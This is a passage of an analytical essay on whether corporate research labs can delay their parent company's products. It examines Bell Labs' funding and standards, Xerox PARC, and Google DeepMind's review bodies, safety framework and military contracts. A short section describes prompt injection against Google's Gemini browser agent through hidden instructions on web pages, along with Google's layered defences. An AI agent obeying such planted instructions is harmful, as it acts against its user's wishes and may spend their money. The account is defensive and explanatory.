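Alphabet may reply that such papers are commercially sensitive. DeepMind Health's hospital contracts, which dealt with fees and patients' records, were also sensitive, but the panel's 2018 report linked to redacted copies of four of them.

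## Does steady funding give a lab a say over products? Bell Labs and Xerox PARC

DeepMind's founders asked Alphabet for ten years of guaranteed funding but never got it. Bell Labs had nearly guaranteed funding for almost sixty years, and Xerox headquarters supported PARC with a generous grant through the 1970s. These two labs should be good tests of whether steady funding gives a lab power over products.

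Both labs used their steady funding for research that few product managers would have ordered. Bell Labs also had considerable authority over telephone equipment, but this seems to have come more from AT&T's monopoly and the Labs' role within the company than from how AT&T funded the Labs. The best-known histories of the two labs contain no case of scientists stopping a parent company's product because it was dangerous.

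### How telephone bills paid for Bell Labs

Until 1984 AT&T ran most of the American telephone network through a group of companies called the Bell System. Local operating companies connected homes and offices, AT&T's Long Lines department carried long-distance calls, and a subsidiary, Western Electric, made the equipment. According to AT&T Bell Laboratories' *Engineering and Operations in the Bell System* (1983), AT&T and Western Electric jointly owned Bell Labs. Because AT&T also owned Western Electric, this arrangement gave the Labs no extra protection.

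Most of the money for research came from a licence fee. Each operating company paid AT&T a share of its revenue in return for engineering, research, patents and financial advice. The early rates in the table come from *Smith v. Illinois Bell Tel. Co.*, a 1930 U.S. Supreme Court ruling on telephone charges in Chicago.

| Period | Fee, as a share of the operating company's revenue | What it covered |
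|---|---|---|
| 1923 to 1925 | 4.5% | Services and the rent of telephone instruments |
| 1926 and 1927 | 4% | The same |
| 1928 | 2% | Services; the operating companies now owned the instruments |
| From January 1929 | 1.5% | Services |
| 1982 | No more than 2.5% | Services |

The drop from 4 to 2 per cent was less drastic than it looks, because at the end of 1927 AT&T sold the instruments to the operating companies and stopped repairing and replacing them. AT&T said it was not trying to profit from the fee. In 1926 it collected $29.85 million and put the cost of the services at just over $29.25 million.

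The fee was dependable because the operating companies had to pay it. *Effects of Deregulation and Divestiture on Research*, a 1985 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, explains that they could not withdraw and had little control over how AT&T spent their contributions. The fee made up at most 50 cents of a $20 monthly telephone bill, and about 30 per cent of it, or about 15 cents, went to research.

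The main threat to this arrangement came from state regulators, who set telephone prices and could stop an operating company from passing the fee on to its customers. Illinois allowed $2.10 a year for each telephone in Chicago, and in 1924 the actual fee exceeded the allowance by $358,952. The Supreme Court accepted that AT&T provided valuable services but wanted the lower court to determine what they cost. Half a century later, some states still occasionally disallowed part of the fee.

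AT&T's headquarters collected the fee and also directed the Labs' work, so researchers still depended on AT&T.

### One year's budget

In 1982 Bell Labs had 25,000 employees and a budget of $2 billion. Applying OTA's percentages to that total gives the following amounts.

| Who paid | For what | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Electric | Design and development of specific products | 54% | $1,080m |
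| AT&T, mostly out of the licence fee | Research and systems engineering | 32% | $640m |
| Operating companies | Computer information systems | 11% | $220m |
| Western Electric | Products for government contracts | 3% | $60m |

Research took about 10 per cent of the whole budget, or $200 million. That leaves roughly $440 million of AT&T's payment for systems engineering, which meant working out what the network needed and how its parts should fit together.

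The steady money for which Bell Labs is famous covered only about a third of its funding. Well over half came from Western Electric, the manufacturer whose products the Labs designed. On paper, most of the Labs' engineers were as dependent on a product unit as engineers in a lab funded by contracts. But Western Electric could not easily have moved its work to another lab, because AT&T did about 99 per cent of its research and development inside the Bell System.

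The research money did allow managers to wait for results. Riordan (2010), in *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money*, describes how the physicist John Bardeen arrived at Bell Labs in early 1946 and looked into why his colleagues' attempts at a semiconductor amplifier had failed. He suspected that electrons trapped on the surface were blocking the electric field. Managers let him and Walter Brattain study those electrons for more than a year, and the work led to the transistor in late 1947. The researchers had considerable freedom, but they had to work on subjects that might improve AT&T's products and services.

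### After the break-up

The US government sued AT&T in 1974 for monopolising the telephone business. Under the settlement, AT&T gave up its local operating companies on 1 January 1984 and kept Western Electric and Bell Labs. The government's negotiators accepted that basic research might shrink, because they expected innovation from competition to more than make up for it.

The licence fee ended with the old system, and AT&T replaced it with a levy on its remaining businesses, based on their size, staff and revenue. Long-distance calls paid for about half the cost of research, and equipment and information systems paid for the rest. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the national telephone regulator, had to approve the formula to prevent AT&T from charging callers for research on computers. Many of the businesses that paid the levy now had competitors.

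The Labs' staff fell from 25,000 to about 18,000, mainly because of transfers. AT&T moved 4,000 people to a new subsidiary that sold equipment, and another 3,000 went to Bellcore, a lab that the seven new regional telephone companies owned jointly. The number of researchers at AT&T and its offshoots still rose from 1,200 in 1981 to about 1,920 in 1997, before falling to 1,570 in 2001, according to figures cited in the National Research Council's *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006).

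The kind of work changed before the size of the staff did. Riordan writes that managers found it increasingly hard to justify research that might not pay off within several years. According to MIT Technology Review, from the early 1990s about half of the Labs' researchers worked with business units on joint projects that had milestones and timetables.

Bellcore had a different arrangement, in which its seven owners agreed to pay it for most of their research and development for roughly the first five to seven years. Each owner could limit its spending on projects outside a common core, and the owners were starting to compete with one another in businesses such as computer sales. The funding commitment gave Bellcore a good start but did not prevent its owners from later selling it to SAIC, a government contractor. The lab then had to look for other customers and radically change its research.

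### Who decided what Western Electric made

Before 1983, AT&T, Western Electric and Bell Labs shared authority over product design and development. OTA considered this unusual because it gave the Labs some control over a product even after production began.

Bell Labs' control began before a product existed. AT&T, not Western Electric, paid the Labs' systems engineers, who studied what the network needed. Other Labs engineers designed the equipment, and some of them worked in Western Electric's factories. Western Electric's inspectors then checked the finished products against standards that Bell Labs had set.

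Suppose a factory made 10,000 switches for telephone exchanges, and tests on a sample found that the contacts lasted only half as long as the standard required. A factory manager who wanted to ship them anyway could not simply relax the standard, because it belonged to Bell Labs. The Labs' position resembled that of the quality control unit in an American drug factory. But the inspectors worked for Western Electric, and AT&T controlled both companies and could presumably have settled a dispute in favour of either. The Labs' standards probably allowed it to delay products with ordinary faults, but there is no evidence that it had a veto.

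AT&T had good reasons to let its engineers be careful. It owned much of the equipment that Western Electric made and wrote off the cost over 20 to 40 years, so it would pay for repairs if a design was bad. Delay also did AT&T little harm, because customers who wanted a better telephone had to wait for AT&T to offer one. The parent's gain from overruling the lab (G in the earlier condition) was therefore usually small.

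Competition made delay more expensive, and the Labs began to lose their share of control. One of the first markets to open was for private branch exchanges (PBXs), the switchboards that route calls inside an office building. Soon after 1968, AT&T moved nearly all the Labs' PBX staff to one site in Colorado, near the factory that made the switchboards. In 1983 it reorganised its manufacturing by type of product and customer, and gave the head of each business authority over design and development within the Labs.

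The timing suggests that the licence fee was not protecting the Labs' say over products. AT&T began to bring the PBX engineers closer to manufacturing about fifteen years before the fee ended. The 1983 reorganisation left the research department independent of the product businesses, so researchers kept much of their freedom while the Labs lost its share of control over products.

### A warning about missile defence

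The clearest case of Bell Labs objecting to something it was building concerns a weapon. The Labs' official history of the work (Bell Laboratories, 1975) begins in March 1955, when an Army colonel asked for an 18-month study of defences against future air threats, including long-range missiles. The work continued for twenty years.

According to *Missile Defense Thirty Years Ago* (Burr, 2000), a collection of declassified documents, Bell Labs and the Army were proposing a national system by 1965 to protect the United States against Chinese missiles. A panel of the president's scientific advisers recommended against it, but the government decided in 1967 to deploy a limited system. President Nixon revised the system in 1969 and renamed it Safeguard. Safeguard was supposed to protect American missile silos and bombers, and to defend the country against a small attack.

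On 9 April 1970 two senior Bell officials, Julius Molnar and Brockway McMillan, told White House staff that Safeguard would meet its technical specifications but would do very little to defend the country. Six to ten Soviet missiles could destroy the radars that guarded the silos. China could confuse the system with simple decoys such as balloons, which would shrink the protected area to about 200 miles around each site. The officials also blamed the government for exaggerating what Safeguard could do.

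Kissinger (1970), in *Contractor Doubts about Safeguard*, passed the warning to Nixon. The arguments did not impress him, but he thought them "potentially devastating" coming from the company in charge of building the system. His aide Laurence Lynn had pointed out that the arguments had been public for at least a year. Lynn called the officials' account "highly self-serving" and wondered whether Bell was really worried about rising costs or had found a serious technical problem it did not want to admit.

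Lynn had some reason to be suspicious, since the officials blamed almost everyone except Bell. But he also wrote that the programme would not survive if the public learned that its builders had no confidence in it. The warning would therefore have been powerful if made public, even though it contained nothing new. Bell gave it privately and offered to complete the second phase of the work before leaving in an orderly way.

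The White House kept the programme going. A 1972 treaty with the Soviet Union sharply limited missile defence systems, and Congress later closed the only American site, in North Dakota. Bell Labs had warned the government and arranged to leave, but political leaders ended the programme.

Steady funding probably made it easier for Bell Labs to leave defence work, which supplied 30 per cent of its income in 1971 and 2 per cent in 1976. A company that depended on Army contracts could hardly have offered to give up so much, but Bell Labs had the telephone business to support it. This is good evidence that secure money from a parent company helps a lab turn down an outside customer, but not that the lab could resist the parent, because AT&T had its own reasons to leave. Kissinger had already understood that Bell disliked the bad publicity.

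The dispute was also about whether a weapon would work. A defence that fails can be dangerous if a government relies on it, but the officials did not claim that Safeguard would injure anyone if it worked as designed.

### Inventions that AT&T held back

AT&T stopped work at Bell Labs on at least one promising technology. In the early 1930s, Bell Labs engineer Clarence Hickman developed a machine that recorded telephone messages on magnetic tape. Soon after he demonstrated it, AT&T ordered the Labs to end its research into magnetic storage, according to Gizmodo's *How Ma Bell Shelved the Future for 60 Years*. The work stayed hidden until the historian Mark Clark found Hickman's notebook in the company's archives about sixty years later.

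Clark's article *Suppressing Innovation* (1993) describes AT&T's fear that people would use the telephone less if they thought someone might be recording them. Business people might go back to letters, for example, if others could use a recording to hold them to what they said in a negotiation. AT&T also discouraged other companies from developing magnetic recording. Answering machines that used it did not go on sale in the United States until 1953.

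A company might reasonably hold back a recording device that threatened its customers' privacy, but AT&T seems to have cared about privacy mainly because losing it would reduce the number of calls. Clark wrote that the achievement was "hidden by the upper management of both Bell Labs and AT&T", so the Labs' own leaders took part, and this was not a case of researchers restraining a reckless parent company.

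Other inventions came out slowly for different reasons. Jon Gertner, a historian of Bell Labs quoted in Slashdot's *What Made Bell Labs So Successful?*, writes that engineers there conceived of a cellular telephone network in the late 1940s but only began testing one, in Chicago, in the late 1970s. AT&T had no competitor to hurry it, but the engineering was also hard, and the FCC resisted setting aside radio frequencies for years. A 1956 antitrust settlement also barred AT&T from selling products such as computers and electronic components to the public.

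The National Research Council gives a simpler explanation for much of the delay. As a monopoly, AT&T had little reason to innovate quickly in its services. The Council reports that AT&T adopted a number of the Labs' technologies very slowly or not at all. There is no sign that the Labs caused any of these delays by exercising autonomy over safety.

### When "harm to the network" protected the monopoly

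For decades AT&T had a near-veto over other companies' telephone equipment because its terms of service prohibited customers from attaching any device that the telephone company had not supplied. AT&T defended this rule as a safety measure, saying that outside equipment could harm the network.

The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that fitted over a telephone's mouthpiece so that others in the room could not hear the caller. It had no electrical parts, but AT&T opposed it, and in 1955 the FCC agreed that it impaired the telephone service, essentially because it made callers sound quieter and less clear. A federal appeals court overturned the decision the next year. The judges noted that a caller could produce the same effect by cupping a hand over the mouthpiece, which AT&T did not forbid.

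Thomas Carter, a Texas businessman, designed the Carterfone to connect people with two-way radios, such as workers in remote oilfields, to the telephone network. The user placed an ordinary telephone handset in a cradle, so no wire ran between the radio and the network. In 1968 the FCC found that the Carterfone did not harm the network and ruled that AT&T's ban was unreasonable. Telephone companies could still refuse equipment that caused harm.

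Some of the danger was real, because a badly made device wired directly to a telephone line could give a repair worker an electric shock or send a signal strong enough to disturb other people's calls. In 1970 a panel of the National Academy of Sciences agreed that uncontrolled connections could be harmful. AT&T dealt with the danger by making customers rent a protective device from the telephone company. Later in the 1970s the FCC introduced a registration programme that let other manufacturers' equipment connect directly if it met published technical limits.

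The ban had been worth a great deal to AT&T. OTA reports that AT&T's share of American PBX sales fell from 100 per cent to 24 per cent within eight years after customers became free to buy from other manufacturers. AT&T's higher prices and slow development explain part of the fall, but the ban had protected it from the consequences of both.

AT&T's safety claims could sound convincing partly because its engineers, including those at Bell Labs, knew the network better than anyone. An outsider such as Carter had to prove that his device would not harm a system he did not control. A lab's expertise can therefore help its parent company block a competitor, as well as help protect the public from the parent.

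The two cases also suggest that a warning is easier to believe when the parent would lose money by acting on it, such as an objection from its lab to one of its own launches. A warning that keeps a rival out of the market needs checking by someone with nothing to gain. The FCC's published limits helped because a manufacturer could test its equipment against them instead of asking its main competitor for permission.

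### Xerox PARC and the distance from products

Xerox opened PARC in California, more than two thousand miles from its copier engineers in Rochester, New York. Headquarters paid for the lab out of a central research budget, so product managers had little reason to care whether its projects succeeded.

In 1973, PARC's researchers built the Alto, a personal computer with a mouse and a screen that could display pictures as well as text. They soon connected Altos through a network called Ethernet. Xerox made well over a thousand Altos, mostly for its own staff and selected outside users. In the late 1970s, it decided against selling a version of the Alto and instead backed a word processor from its office products division in Dallas. In 1981, Xerox launched the Star, a computer based on PARC's ideas. One workstation cost more than $16,000.

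The laser printer did much better. Gary Starkweather had started working on the idea in Rochester, where his manager wanted him to drop it. He moved to PARC in 1971 and built a working printer by modifying a Xerox copier. Xerox launched a commercial laser printer, the 9700, in 1977, and it became one of the company's most profitable products.

The laser printer and the Alto had the same steady funding, so funding cannot explain why Xerox treated them differently. The laser printer used a copier's machinery, and Xerox's sales staff could sell it to customers who already paid for copies by the page. To sell the Alto, Xerox would have had to build a new kind of business and disappoint a division that had its own machine. PARC's influence on products depended on whether someone with authority over them wanted what the lab had invented.

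Starkweather's move does show one way a separate lab could help with safety. Another part of the company had its own money, so he could continue research that his manager had discouraged. A researcher whose manager did not want to hear about a hazard could keep studying it in the same way. Stopping the product would still require someone in the product business to listen.

### Leaving with the technology

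Many of PARC's researchers took their ideas elsewhere. The business scholar Henry Chesbrough studied 35 companies that left Xerox's research labs with Xerox technology between 1979 and 1998. By 2001, the combined stock market value of those that had gone public was about twice Xerox's.

This comparison makes Xerox's losses look larger than they probably were. A few companies, especially Adobe and 3Com, accounted for much of the total, and many of the 35 failed. Xerox's share price had also collapsed by then. Chesbrough's *Graceful Exits and Missed Opportunities* (2002) argues that the successful companies became valuable partly by finding new products and customers after leaving Xerox, which Xerox might never have done with the same technology. In most cases Xerox had already stopped funding the work or was about to.

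The spin-offs are better evidence that researchers could leave than that they could stop a product. Xerox often let its technology go because it saw little value in it, and it would presumably have fought harder to keep its copier technology. Leaving also put the technology on the market sooner, whereas researchers worried about a danger would want to delay it.

Xerox was short of money when it made PARC a subsidiary in 2002, and it wanted the lab to earn more from outside clients. Being a separate company did not give PARC a say over Xerox's products. When Xerox donated the lab to SRI International in 2023, Xerox kept most of the patent rights.

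### What studies of central funding measure

Bell Labs and PARC were exceptional, so a larger group of companies is also worth examining. Argyres and Silverman (2004), in *R&D, organization structure, and the development of corporate technological knowledge*, compared companies with centralized research to companies that left research to their business units. They expected centralized research to draw on a wider range of technologies and have more influence on later inventions, because units that control their own research have to bargain with one another before they can cooperate.

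They tested this with patents. A patent lists the earlier patents it builds on, so researchers can count how many later inventions cite it and how many fields those inventions come from. A new kind of battery cited in later patents for cars, telephones and medical implants would score higher on both counts than a slightly better hinge for one model of telephone. The companies with central research did tend to produce the broader and more influential inventions. Arora, Belenzon and Rios (2014) also found that such companies obtained more patents for each dollar of research.

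These results fit the history of Bell Labs, but they don't prove that central funding causes better research. A company with ambitious long-term plans may set up a central lab, but it might have produced influential patents without one. Argyres, Rios and Silverman (2019) point out that the earlier studies compared companies at one moment, so those studies could not establish how a change in structure would change the inventions. They instead studied companies that reorganised, and found that after these companies centralised research, inventors who had previously worked apart became more connected.

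Better connections might also help with safety, since a chemist who knows the people working on batteries is more likely to hear that a new material catches fire. These studies support the claim that central funding encourages broad research, but they cannot test whether it helps a lab stop a product, because they rely on patents and a company does not file a patent when it cancels a product.

Secure funding let Bardeen spend more than a year on a problem with no certain use, and it let Bell Labs give up most of its defence work. But it did not stop AT&T from shelving Hickman's recorder or putting product executives in charge of the Labs' designs. The histories of Bell Labs and PARC do not show what either parent company would have done if its lab had refused to approve a dangerous product.

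The most useful evidence would be a record of Bell Labs refusing to approve a Western Electric product because it might hurt someone, and of AT&T's reply. Such a refusal may have happened without being mentioned in the histories. Engineers who set standards for millions of telephones must have rejected some unsafe designs, and most of those decisions would have seemed too routine to write about. Hickman's notebook sat in AT&T's archives for about sixty years before anyone outside the company knew what it contained.

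## Does integration strengthen or weaken a lab's power to delay? Google DeepMind since 2023

Bell Labs' engineers lost some of their say over switchboards as AT&T moved them closer to the factory. Google has moved DeepMind towards its products faster and further than AT&T moved those engineers. Since 2023 it has merged the lab with its other main AI team, given it the Gemini chatbot app, and made it responsible for the models behind Google's search engine.

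A Google DeepMind committee now approves the release of Google's AI models, a formal power that DeepMind never had on its own. But the lab also has to release those models on time, and there is no public case of it holding back a finished model that Google's management wanted to launch. The clearest refusal on record concerned a $100 million drone contest, and Google signed a much broader military agreement about ten weeks later.

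### Before and after ChatGPT

Google had working chatbots well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It announced one called LaMDA in May 2021 but let only limited groups of outsiders try it. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives had refused to let two researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, release a chatbot, partly because it did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. Both left in 2021 to found Character.AI. DeepMind described its own chatbot, Sparrow, in a 2022 paper but never released it to the general public.

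So Google could be cautious before it integrated DeepMind, although safety was probably not the only reason. Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, told staff in December 2022 that a mistake would damage Google's reputation more than a start-up's. Google also lost little by waiting as long as no rival had a popular chatbot.

After ChatGPT's release, Google had more to lose by delaying its own AI products. In January 2023 The New York Times reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept, and had created a "green lane" to speed up its fairness reviews. Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March. Bloomberg reported the next month that members of an internal review team had judged Bard not ready because it could cause harm, and that their manager had overruled them. The manager replied that she had added to their list of risks and passed it to a group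 of senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch.

In both accounts, the reviewers could only warn, and executives decided. DeepMind was still a separate lab and apparently had no say, since Bard ran on another team's model. Its separation from the business did not slow the launch that most worried staff.

### What the merger changed

On 20 April 2023, Google combined DeepMind with Google Brain, the AI team in its research division. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) told staff that building advanced AI safely required greater speed and simpler decisions. Pichai wrote that the new unit would help Google build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly" (quoted in PYMNTS, *Google Reportedly Moving DeepMind From Research to AI Products*). In his message, Hassabis also announced a board to oversee research progress and added a vice-president of product to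 his leadership team, but he mentioned no new body for safety.

Alba and Love (2023) reported in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* that Alphabet had already stopped counting DeepMind among its "Other Bets", the group of speculative businesses, and had begun to include it in corporate costs. Alphabet said this reflected the use of DeepMind's technology in its other businesses.

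The merger did mean that any veto over the lab's models would also cover Google Brain's work. In April 2024 Pichai also moved the remaining model-building teams from Google Research into the lab, which became the single point of access for product teams that wanted a model. A manager whom Google DeepMind turned down would now struggle to find a comparable model elsewhere in the company.

The same reorganisation moved some of Google's responsibility teams into the lab. Pichai promised standard launch requirements for AI features and more "red team" testing, in which staff attack a product to find its weaknesses. In October 2024 he also moved the Gemini app team into the lab so that new models would reach the app faster.

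This last transfer changed the lab's position more than the merger did. The head of the lab could previously object to another manager's product, but now answers for both the models and the app through which Google sells them. If the lab's testers discovered in July that strangers could trick an AI assistant into sending them money, the person they warned might also have promised to launch it on 1 September. That person could order a repair at once, without the risk of a stalemate between managers, but no one of equal rank would have the job of arguing for delay.

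Google's Gemini agent in the Chrome browser is an example of how this can go well. It faces almost the same danger as in the assistant case, since a web page can contain hidden instructions. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), the agent scans each page for such instructions, a second AI model blocks actions that don't match what the user asked for, and the agent needs the user's confirmation before it pays for anything. Safety staff can make changes like these early in a design, when they take little work. The changes are evidence of influence over a product, but Google does not say in the report whether the reviewers could have delayed the launch if the product team had refused to make them.

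### Who reviews a Gemini release

Several committees review the lab's work. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes the Responsibility and Safety Council as a longstanding internal review group. Lila Ibrahim, the lab's chief operating officer, and Helen King, its vice-president for responsibility, chair the council, which checks research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles and advises the teams involved. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, leads the AGI Safety Council, which focuses on extreme risks from future systems. The lab's description does not mention a veto for either council.

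According to Google, a committee called the Launch Review forum approves model releases. Applications built on those models, such as a shopping assistant, go through other reviews. The AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and Alphabet board members, sits above these reviews and makes recommendations about long-term risks and opportunities.

| Body | Published role | Can it stop a release? |
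|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Reviews projects against the AI Principles and advises teams | No stated power to do so |
| AGI Safety Council | Guards against extreme risks from powerful systems | No stated power to do so; in 2025 it was among the bodies that could approve response plans |
| Launch Review forum | Approves releases of AI models | Yes, by withholding approval, unless someone senior overrules it |
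| Application reviews | Check products built on the models | Probably, for the product in question |
| AGI Futures Council | Advises management and Alphabet's board | No, it recommends |

Google has not published a list of the forum's members or said whether a single member can block a release. The committees are internal, so the managers who set them up can presumably overrule or abolish them, as Google abolished its outside advisory council in 2019. The forum can therefore at most delay a release, and Pichai and Alphabet's board make the final decision.

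Google DeepMind has a written policy for the worst risks, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1. It sets "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could contribute to severe harm without added safeguards. The levels cover weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, large-scale manipulation of people, and the automation of AI research.

Suppose a new Gemini model crosses an "alert threshold" on tests of knowledge useful for biological weapons. This prompts a closer study of how near the model is to the critical level. If it has reached that level, the developers build safeguards, such as training the model to refuse and monitoring for misuse, and testers try to get round them. The lab then writes a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It can release the model only after "the appropriate governance function" agrees.

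That phrase doesn't specify who decides. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) gave examples of bodies that would approve a response plan after an alert, namely its two councils and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. It also said a plan might put deployment, or even further development, on hold. The corresponding passage in version 3.1 omits the hold, and the new section on governance names no committee. A reviewer at the research organisation GovAI complains in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the new version doesn't explain who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

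The newer versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* are stronger in other ways. Version 2.0 required approval only before "general availability". Version 3.0, from September 2025, extended this requirement to external deployments and, for models that could speed up AI research, to large-scale use inside Google. Version 3.1 added "tracked" levels that prompt a review at a lower degree of danger.

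The current test for acceptable risk also gives the lab wide discretion. When judging the danger of misuse, Google DeepMind may consider whether other companies already sell similar models with weaker safeguards, because its own release would then add less risk. This reasoning is sensible for one company, but if every developer followed it, the least careful one would lower the standard for all of them.

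California's SB 53 may give this approval step some legal force, but it can't do much to protect a reviewer's refusal if the company has not said which reviewer has to agree. The framework could name the Launch Review forum and the only people who may overrule it. This would take Google little effort and make the promise much easier to check.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its late safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, a document describing a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. The company had promised at a summit in Seoul the year before to report publicly on these subjects. It told reporters that it had tested the model and regarded the release as experimental. Google published a short model card 22 days later, which outside experts criticised for containing little information about the model's dangers. It published a fuller technical report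 in late April.

In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had checked its models.

The word "experimental" mattered because the framework then in force required approval of a safety case only before general availability. Google could release the model to the public first and finish the paperwork later without clearly breaking its own policy. Version 3.0 of the framework closed that gap six months later. The timing suggests that a public dispute can improve a company's rules even when it comes too late to affect the product, though it doesn't prove that the criticism caused the change.

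The technical report found that the model had not reached any critical level but had crossed the alert threshold for help with serious cyber attacks. Google responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards, while keeping the model available. That may have been the right decision, since the alert is designed as an early warning, but outsiders would especially want to know what the reviewers recommended in a case like this.

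Google handled Gemini 3 better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Google, it published a report with the launch explaining how it had tested the model against the critical levels, gave the AI Security Institute early access, and obtained assessments from independent testing companies. The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro was about disclosure, and nobody has produced evidence that a reviewer tried and failed to stop that release.

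Google DeepMind has also restricted what its researchers publish. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that "strategic" papers on generative AI faced a six-month embargo and needed approval from several people. Current and former staff said the lab had become more reluctant to release papers that helped competitors or made Gemini look bad beside rival models. Two of them said it had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT. A person close to the lab denied that it blocked security papers and said it published them under a policy that gives the affected company time to respond.

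Safety is one decent reason to keep some research private, because a detailed paper on how to attack a model can help attackers. But limits on publishing also weaken the lab's power to warn, the lowest of its powers. DeepMind Health's reviewers could publish whatever they found about its products, while a Google DeepMind researcher who finds a serious fault in Gemini needs permission to publish from people with an interest in Gemini's success.

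### Has safety delayed a release?

The nearest thing to a public safety delay came soon after the merger. Google announced the Gemini models in December 2023 but held back the largest, Gemini Ultra, until February 2024. Pichai and Hassabis said they were completing "extensive trust and safety checks", including tests by outsiders, and were also refining the model. Google had chosen the timetable itself, and no report suggests that anyone in the company argued for an earlier launch and lost. The delay is good evidence that the lab could build time for testing into its plans, but it shows little about what would happen in a dispute.

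A few weeks after Ultra's release, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people because Gemini had been producing historically absurd ones, such as racially diverse Nazi soldiers. The feature stayed off for about six months. The pictures had embarrassed Google around the world before the company acted, so it had an obvious commercial reason to stop.

The longest known delay seems to have been unrelated to safety. Google promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June 2026, then missed that date and another in July, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). Three of the lab's engineers told Nolan that Google had not given coding enough priority. Sources at the company told Axios that low morale was partly to blame. Google said in August that the model was in testing.

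This scarcity of public cases is only weak evidence that the lab lacks influence over releases, because companies rarely announce that a product was nearly unsafe, and a problem fixed early enough never causes a delay. But with so few public cases, outsiders have to take the lab's influence largely on trust.

### What became of the limit on weapons

Google's policy on military work is easier to test because the company wrote down a limit and then came under pressure to drop it. Its 2018 AI Principles listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose was to injure people and surveillance that violated international norms. Google removed the list on 4 February 2025.

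An interviewer asked Hassabis that spring whether he had compromised, given that DeepMind's founders had sold the lab to Google on a promise about military use. Hassabis said he had not, arguing that the world had become much more dangerous, that democratic values might not win out, and that Google needed to work with governments. He said the principle had always been that benefits must "substantially outweigh" the risk of harm, and that Google would still respect international law and human rights.

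This is partly reasonable, because a flat ban from 2018 might rule out systems that many people would want a democracy to have, such as one that shoots down incoming missiles. But replacing a ban set in advance on building certain weapons with a promise to weigh benefits against harms leaves the decision to whoever does the weighing. Employees who had relied on the old list could no longer point to anything the company had clearly ruled out.

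In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Under the reported wording, Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The agreement gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions, and requires the company to help adjust Gemini's safety settings if the government asks. Nolan reported that Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the restrictions "meaningless weasel words". More than 580 Google employees signed an open letter urging Pichai to reconsider.

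Google's managers told staff that supplying commercial models on industry-standard terms was a responsible way to support national security. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon did sign deals on similar terms. Google also knew that refusing could be expensive, because the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop its own limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. A federal appeals court upheld that designation in September.

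The agreement also makes Hassabis's test hard to apply. To judge whether benefits outweigh harms, Google needs to know what the military is doing with the model, and on a classified network it may never find out. Google could weigh the benefits and harms when it signed, but would have little chance to do so again later.

Alex Turner, the safety researcher who resigned in June over the agreement, has given the most detailed account of the opposition. He says he spent months trying to stop the deal, and that senior managers assured him Google would not accept such terms. He thought executives could ignore a hundred ordinary engineers but not a few researchers who were hard to replace, so he tried to win over Jeff Dean, by then Google's chief scientist. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to help. On 1 April Turner sent Hassabis a proposal for an internal review body. Hassabis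 told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it, and Turner says he had not received an evaluation when Google signed the deal.

This is Turner's side of the story, and outsiders can't check much of it because he doesn't quote private conversations. He concedes that the policy staff may have had a legitimate reason for their silence. Dean publicly supported Anthropic's court case against the Pentagon, and he or Hassabis may have argued against the deal in private. Still, the account establishes fairly well that a safety researcher had no recognised way to get a decision on an objection before the contract was signed.

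Turner's theory about scarce researchers matches the earlier condition for when a parent company keeps a promise, because overruling the lab would hurt the company much more if a few essential people left as a result. But those researchers have to threaten to leave before the company decides, and the threat has to be credible. Within months Google lost several such people anyway. Dean left to start a company, Noam Shazeer, who had returned to help lead Gemini, went to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper went to Anthropic. Nolan's sources attributed the departures mainly to poaching, the prospect of valuable shares at rival labs, and frustration at falling behind.

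### The contest Google left

On 11 February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build swarms of autonomous drones that respond to voice commands, even though its entry had been among the successful ones. Bloomberg, which saw records of the decision, reported that the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review. Google officially cited a lack of "resourcing".

This is the best public evidence that an internal review at Google can stop a project. The reviewers apparently judged a specific use, and the company gave up a project it had a real chance of winning. This happened a year after Google removed its ban on weapons work, so the reviews could still have an effect without the ban.

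It is unclear from the reported records whether the reviewers made the decision or only advised on it. The sum was also tiny for Alphabet, and even the winner would have had to share the prize money or wait for it. The classified agreement was worth more to Google commercially and politically, and refusing it risked the treatment Anthropic received. These events are consistent with a parent company that gives way on small matters and insists on large ones.

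A more generous explanation is that reviewers may have honestly applied the same test to both, rejecting the contest and accepting the agreement. A contest to build drone swarms is plainly about weapons, while a general-purpose model on a military network can summarise reports or plan fuel deliveries. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing whether the same people reviewed the classified deal and what they advised.

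### The reorganisation of August 2026

Google DeepMind was under pressure to speed up months before Hassabis handed the running of the lab to Kavukcuoglu on 5 August 2026. At a town hall that April, Sergey Brin urged hundreds of employees to move faster as Anthropic pulled ahead, according to Reuters' *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026).

Pichai and Hassabis wrote that Kavukcuoglu oversees Gemini's development, the lab's frontier research and the teams behind the Gemini app. In his own message, Kavukcuoglu told staff that the mission to build AI responsibly had not changed and that the lab had to work with "absolute intention and velocity". None of the messages gave Hassabis, as chair, a right to stop a release.

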